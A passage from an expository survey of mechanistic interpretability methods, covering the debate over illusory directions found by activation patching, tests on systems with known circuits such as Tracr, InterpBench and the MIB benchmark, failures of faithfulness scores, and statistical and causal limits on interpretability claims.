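Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the lead. Removing the part of that direction that the model doesn't read eliminated most of the effect. Such parts are easy to find, because the layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with only 768 entries, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions unread. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept most of its effect (127.5%) without its unread part, so Makelov's group consider it a faithful representation.

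They also connect the illusion to fact editing. Patching one direction in a feed-forward block is approximately equivalent to making a rank-one change to the block's weights, as ROME does. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the block didn't store the fact. This would explain why Hase's group could edit facts at layers where tracing showed little effect.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

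Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects are real facts about the geometry of representations, and that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations. Their example is a small network from Makelov's paper that turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and multiplies these by the weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is x. The third neuron carries x to the output, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5.

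The direction of the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), splits into an unread part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a read part (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu's group patch with the read part alone, the output is only 1.8. This removes four fifths of the effect, so the test seems to misclassify the genuine direction as an illusion.

This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but the formula for patching a direction requires a length of exactly 1. Rescaling the vector to that length removes the drop, although Wu's group say in a footnote that it would make the drop larger. The rescaled vector is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the honest direction passes the test.

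But so does the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which Makelov's group call illusory in this network. The output reads only one direction, so all directions with a read part have the same one after rescaling. The test therefore can't separate genuine directions from illusory ones here, and Wu's group are right that this example is a problem for the test. The test does work in the alarm network, where the read part of the suspicious direction is E alone and patching E has no effect. It can also separate directions in GPT-2, where the layer writes to hundreds of entries.

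Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their small network are artificial, since rotating its activations swaps which direction looks "illusory" and which looks genuine. They argue that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the neurons of a feed-forward layer with the residual stream, which are different components.

The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. Wu's group consider 4.2% a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time and their own searches in another model reached about 85%. Makelov's group had already defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a single direction that consistently removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer. That defence is fair, and their purpose doesn't require a strong direction, only one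 that looks meaningful to someone who patches it and nothing else.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what researchers mean by location. If a researcher claims only that changing the direction alters the behaviour, there is no illusion. If she claims that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs, she should also patch the whole component and the read part of the direction. A null result for the whole component isn't conclusive, because two pathways that the model really uses could cancel out. Makelov's group think this is unlikely as a general explanation, because almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

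## How reliable the tests are

The dispute about directions in GPT-2 is hard to settle because nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 does the name task. To check whether a method gives the right answer, researchers need to try it on a system they already understand.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, so a simulation can run the original software exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

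Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. Some of them stopped a single game, so a researcher could easily mistake one for a transistor specialized for Donkey Kong.

The experiment is sound, because Donkey Kong doesn't start without that transistor. But the transistor is misnamed, because no transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that programs use in different combinations. Suppose this transistor helps to carry the 1 in addition, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs a carry while starting. Removing the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need it too. The researcher has the right unit and location, but has named the function after the task she happened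 to test.

Jonas and Kording think lesioning the processor would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single arithmetic operation. They recommend trying methods on well-understood artificial systems before relying on them to study the brain.

### Transformers with known workings

A processor is very different from a trained network, so interpretability researchers have built transformers for the same purpose. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues (2023), compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. Each step of the program is an operation that an attention head or feed-forward block can do, such as finding matching tokens, and the compiler assigns it to a component. The researcher therefore knows the right answer in advance, as with the alarm network. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so they are an easy test.

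InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), trains its networks instead. Training rewards a network for right answers and for responding correctly to patching. Patching a component that stands for one of the program's variables should change the output just as changing that variable would, and patching any other component should leave the output unchanged. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

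This training favours patching, since patching defines the right answer. It also makes backups less likely. If the designers of the alarm network had assigned smoke to A alone, training would have penalised B for having any effect. Good results on such networks therefore don't show that a method can handle redundancy.

### The benchmark for finding circuits

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare methods on a common set of four tasks and five models. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and a small network that they trained, following InterpBench, to do the name task with a known circuit.

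One track of the benchmark asks methods to find the connections that matter for a task. To score a circuit, the benchmark patches everything outside it from a prompt with a different answer and computes

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the gap between the logits of the two answers, and m(nothing) is that gap when everything is patched. If m is 3 for the whole model, −3 when everything is patched and 1.5 for a circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75. A circuit that leaves out heads opposing the right answer might reach m = 6, which gives a faithfulness of (6 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 1.5.

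Whether 1.5 is better than 0.75 depends on the purpose, so the benchmark has two measures. Both cover circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the model's connections in the circuit and f(k) is the circuit's faithfulness:

performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

distance from the model = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.75 up to half the model's size and 1 after that. The method gets a performance ratio of 0.875 and a distance of 0.125. If a second method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 up to half the model's size and 1 after that, it gets a performance ratio of 1.25 and a distance of 0.25. The second method is better at finding components that help with the task but worse at reproducing what the model does.

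For the network with a known circuit, Mueller and colleagues could check the answer directly. They computed the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. These are some of the results:

| Method | Distance: GPT-2, name task | Distance: Llama-3.1, hard science questions | Known circuit: chance of correct ranking |
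|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching with gradients averaged between the two activations | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Similarity of what one component writes to what the next reads | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

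Averaging the gradient at points between the two inputs did best overall on the two measures. This helps when a unit's effect isn't proportional to the change in its activation. In the version of the alarm network where T rises smoothly but steeply, averaging the gradient at five points along A's change raises the estimate of A's effect from 0.07 to 0.98, where the true effect is 0.99.

The last column is more troubling because exact patching, which had the lowest distance on GPT-2, did worse than guessing on the one network whose circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples, but noise alone should push a ranking towards 0.5, not below it. The similarity method, which doesn't intervene, had poor distances but ranked the known connections as well as the best method overall. This is only one network, and even the random scores averaged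 0.44, so small differences in the column mean little. Still, the results give no reason to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits also finds the right connections.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that opened the benchmark to other teams. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One successful approach averaged the scores of several existing methods, and another discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of the data. On the name task in GPT-2, the best performance ratio rose to 2.43, from 1.85 among the benchmark's attribution methods. There was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure. None of the submitted methods has a reported score on the network with the known circuit, so the gains are in faithfulness only.

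### The benchmark for finding variables

In the benchmark's other track, researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps of a computation and try to find where the model represents one of them. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1. To test a proposed location for the carry, a researcher patches it, replacing its value with the one it has when the model adds 30 and 47, which needs no carry. If the location is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such patches that produce the predicted answer.

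These are average scores across layers:

| What the method patches | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Position of the right choice, Llama-3.1 | Carried 1, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by distributed alignment search | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the activation vector | 66 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| The whole vector | 48 | 46 | 35 |

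The cities come from RAVEL, a dataset used only in this track. Learned directions usually did best, which is unsurprising because the search trains them on the same kind of patch that the benchmark uses for scoring. A high score also doesn't rule out the subspace illusion.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" to mean any entry of a vector, including entries of the residual stream. Their result is therefore not evidence for neurons in the narrower sense of units with their own non-linearity. It is still evidence against assuming that an autoencoder's features are the model's natural units, at least for the variables they tested.

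No method convincingly found the carry in addition, and in Gemma-2 the scores were at chance. The model may represent the carry in a form these methods can't find, or it may not add by carrying at all. We can't tell from a low score whether the method is bad or the hypothesis is wrong, because here, unlike in InterpBench, nobody knows whether the model has a carry variable.

In the later competition, two methods that added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search raised the average score for continents in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 83 and 84. Only one of them has a reported score for the carry, 53, compared with 54 for the original method. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough non-linear method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. Control tasks expose the same problem in probes, and these methods need a similar control.

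### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A benchmark can identify the right circuit only if better circuits score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* without using a search method. They took circuits from InterpBench and from published studies of language models, and replaced some of the components or connections with others, keeping the size the same. For each pair of circuits, they then compared how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on one set of prompts (a common faithfulness score) with how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts.

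When the excluded parts were patched with activations from other prompts, the circuit with the worse answers got the better score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. These errors were often much more frequent when zeros were used instead for the faithfulness score. On a task that requires choosing a later year, they rose from 4.4% to 53.4% of pairs. In one InterpBench network, the altered circuit scored higher than the known one in 71.7% of comparisons, although its answers matched the model's 61 percentage points less often on average.

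Part of the difference between zeros and patching may arise because Geng and colleagues always used patching to measure the answers on new prompts, which favours a faithfulness score that also uses patching. This matters less for the InterpBench comparison, where the known circuit is correct by design.

They attribute the errors to the replaced inputs that the circuit's intact components receive, since a circuit can score well because it suits the replacements. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 misrankings that they had selected for this test, which supports their explanation. The problem also affects circuits that researchers would find in practice. Among circuits that four automated search methods found in language models, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even with patching.

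### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even a perfect score can't identify the right explanation if several explanations get one. The alarm network's five neurons form only 32 possible sets, few enough to list. A set passes if the alarm is correct on all four inputs while every neuron outside the set is held at zero.

Six sets pass, each containing T, C and at least one of A and B, with or without D. Requiring the smallest possible set still leaves two, {A, C, T} and {B, C, T}. Holding the excluded neurons at their means gives the same six. If the researcher resamples them instead, only {A, B, C, T} and {A, B, C, D, T} pass, because a random value of A or B can set off a false alarm. The smallest set is then unique and correctly includes both smoke neurons that T reads.

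So a researcher who finds that {A, C, T} passes can say that A is enough to signal smoke, but not that A is *the* location of smoke detection. To make the second claim, she would also have to show that the alternatives fail.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) carried out this kind of exhaustive search on small trained networks and found that many explanations passed the same tests. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites that work and a study by Chen and colleagues (2026), who searched language models for circuits that overlap as little as possible and found several that do the same task. Nobody can list every candidate in a large model, so a claim that one is unique usually rests on the search having found no others. This is weak evidence if the search stops at the first success.

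Sheng and Fu show that even a comparison between two circuits can depend on a choice as minor as how to break ties. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in different versions. The overlap was high when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Suppose two models each have three clearly important heads, none in common, and the same hundred heads tied for the other seven places. A rule that picks the lowest-numbered heads chooses the same seven in both models, whereas two random selections would have about half a head in common on average.

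### Random networks and the number of tests

A search that tests enough candidates will find some that pass by chance. If none of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons had anything to do with a property, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would pick out about 369 of them. Joshi and colleagues compare this risk to a known problem in analysing data with many variables. They cite Bennett and colleagues (2009), who scanned the brain of a dead salmon and found apparent activity, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests.

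They also cite Méloux and colleagues' warning that structure can score well on a respectable-looking metric and still be no different from a random baseline. One such baseline comes from running the whole procedure, including the search for units and the choice of the best result, on a network with random weights. If the procedure finds an equally convincing "French neuron" in a network that has learned nothing, the original result is not evidence of anything learned. Ablating matched random units is a different control, which tests whether the chosen units matter more than others in the same trained network.

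A random network can be a poor comparison because it can't do the task. A patch often has no correct answer to restore, and a method may fail for that reason alone, so passing this control is only weak evidence that the method is reliable.

### Bounds on the effect of an intervention

Researchers usually report the average effect of a patch on a few thousand prompts as a single number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes adding bounds that hold even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when she likes them. The score must lie between 0 and 1. For a number of tests n that she fixes in advance, the true average lies within this distance of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ:

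√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69/4,000) = 0.030. If she checks after every test, she has many chances to stop on a lucky result, so the bound has to be wider. Asiaee divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

At n = 2,000, δₙ is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ and the distance grows to √(19.4/4,000) = 0.070.

Asiaee applied this to circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads gave an average recovery of 0.972 over 2,000 tests. The wider bound supports a true average of at least 0.972 − 0.070 = 0.902. A more complicated bound that accounts for how much the scores vary reduces the margin to about 0.005 and supports a minimum of 0.966.

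Testing many units also requires wider bounds. To keep the chance of any error across all 144 heads in the model at 5%, the researcher can divide δ by 144. With n fixed in advance, this widens the bound from 0.030 to 0.047, a modest enough increase that researchers have little reason to leave such bounds out.

But a narrow bound can give false confidence in a wrong claim. A circuit of just three name mover heads had a recovery of 0.964, nearly as high as that of the 13-head circuit. Restoring these late heads also restores what earlier heads contributed to them, so the result doesn't show that three heads do the whole task. Asiaee acknowledges that the bounds concern how accurate a measurement is and can't show whether it measures the right thing.

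Clipping scores to the range from 0 to 1 can also change the average. Suppose patching a unit gives a recovery of 0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the other half. The true average is 0, but counting negative values as 0 raises it to 0.05. A bound around 0.05 would then appear to confirm a small positive effect.

The bound also holds only for the interventions the researcher samples. Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a simplified version of it while swapping internal values between inputs. The two agreed 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

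### Other prompts, training runs and models

Testing a result on more prompts of the same kind doesn't show that it holds for other kinds. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which ablating a circuit removes a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit proves unreliable when the prompts change. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues checks for a mild version of this problem, since its hidden test set for the name task uses new names and objects. It doesn't test whether the circuit also works with a different sentence structure.

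Testing a claim on another model requires deciding what counts as the same unit. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 2 of layer 4 shouldn't be expected to do the same job after retraining. He proposes comparing units by what they do, when they appear in training, how deep in the network they are, how they connect to other components and where they lie in the space of possible weights.

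He then looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine training runs of each. These heads appeared at very similar times in runs of the same size. The timing was also similar across sizes, although the heads emerged earlier and more steeply in larger models. This is encouraging, but Trott chose an especially simple kind of head and measured only where it attends. The results show that the attention pattern is general, but without an intervention they don't show that the heads have the same effect. The recurrent networks in the first section solved one task with two, three or four units, so a function can be general even when the number of units behind it varies.

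How a circuit responds to ablation may depend on the model's design as well as its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three kinds of circuit in six models. In models whose attention heads share keys and values in groups, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and broke cleanly under ablation. Circuits were more spread out and harder to disrupt in models where every head has its own keys and values. With only six models, other differences in training could contribute to this result, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a clean ablation in one family of models will work in another.

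### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Some failures to generalise come from claiming more than the evidence supports even for the original model. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a ladder of three kinds of causal question, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence for a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

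| Rung | Question | A claim the evidence can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do these activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts. | This is the mechanism of refusal, and it will work on new kinds of attack. |
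| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse this particular request? | This change would have caused refusal here. | It would do so for other requests. |

Probes, selectivity scores and lists of activating text provide observations, while steering, ablation and patching are interventions. An intervention's average effect can hide differences between cases. In the alarm network, forcing A on raises the share of inputs that sound the alarm from 75% to 100%, but it changes the outcome for only one of the four inputs, clean air.

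Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a particular activation. Doctors can't give the same patient the drug and withhold it at the same moment, but a researcher can run a network again on exactly the same input with one activation changed. As Asiaee notes of the networks in that framework, nothing random happens inside, so the result is fixed once the input and the change are fixed. (If the model picks its words at random, she can compare probabilities instead.)

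The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept. It is easy to check whether the alarm would have stayed silent if A and B had been 0, but checking whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful requires knowing which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and rerunning the model can't show that. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart. A researcher can shrink the class by finding an input or intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results. The mute button does this for "smoke or gas" and "sound the alarm" as descriptions of T.
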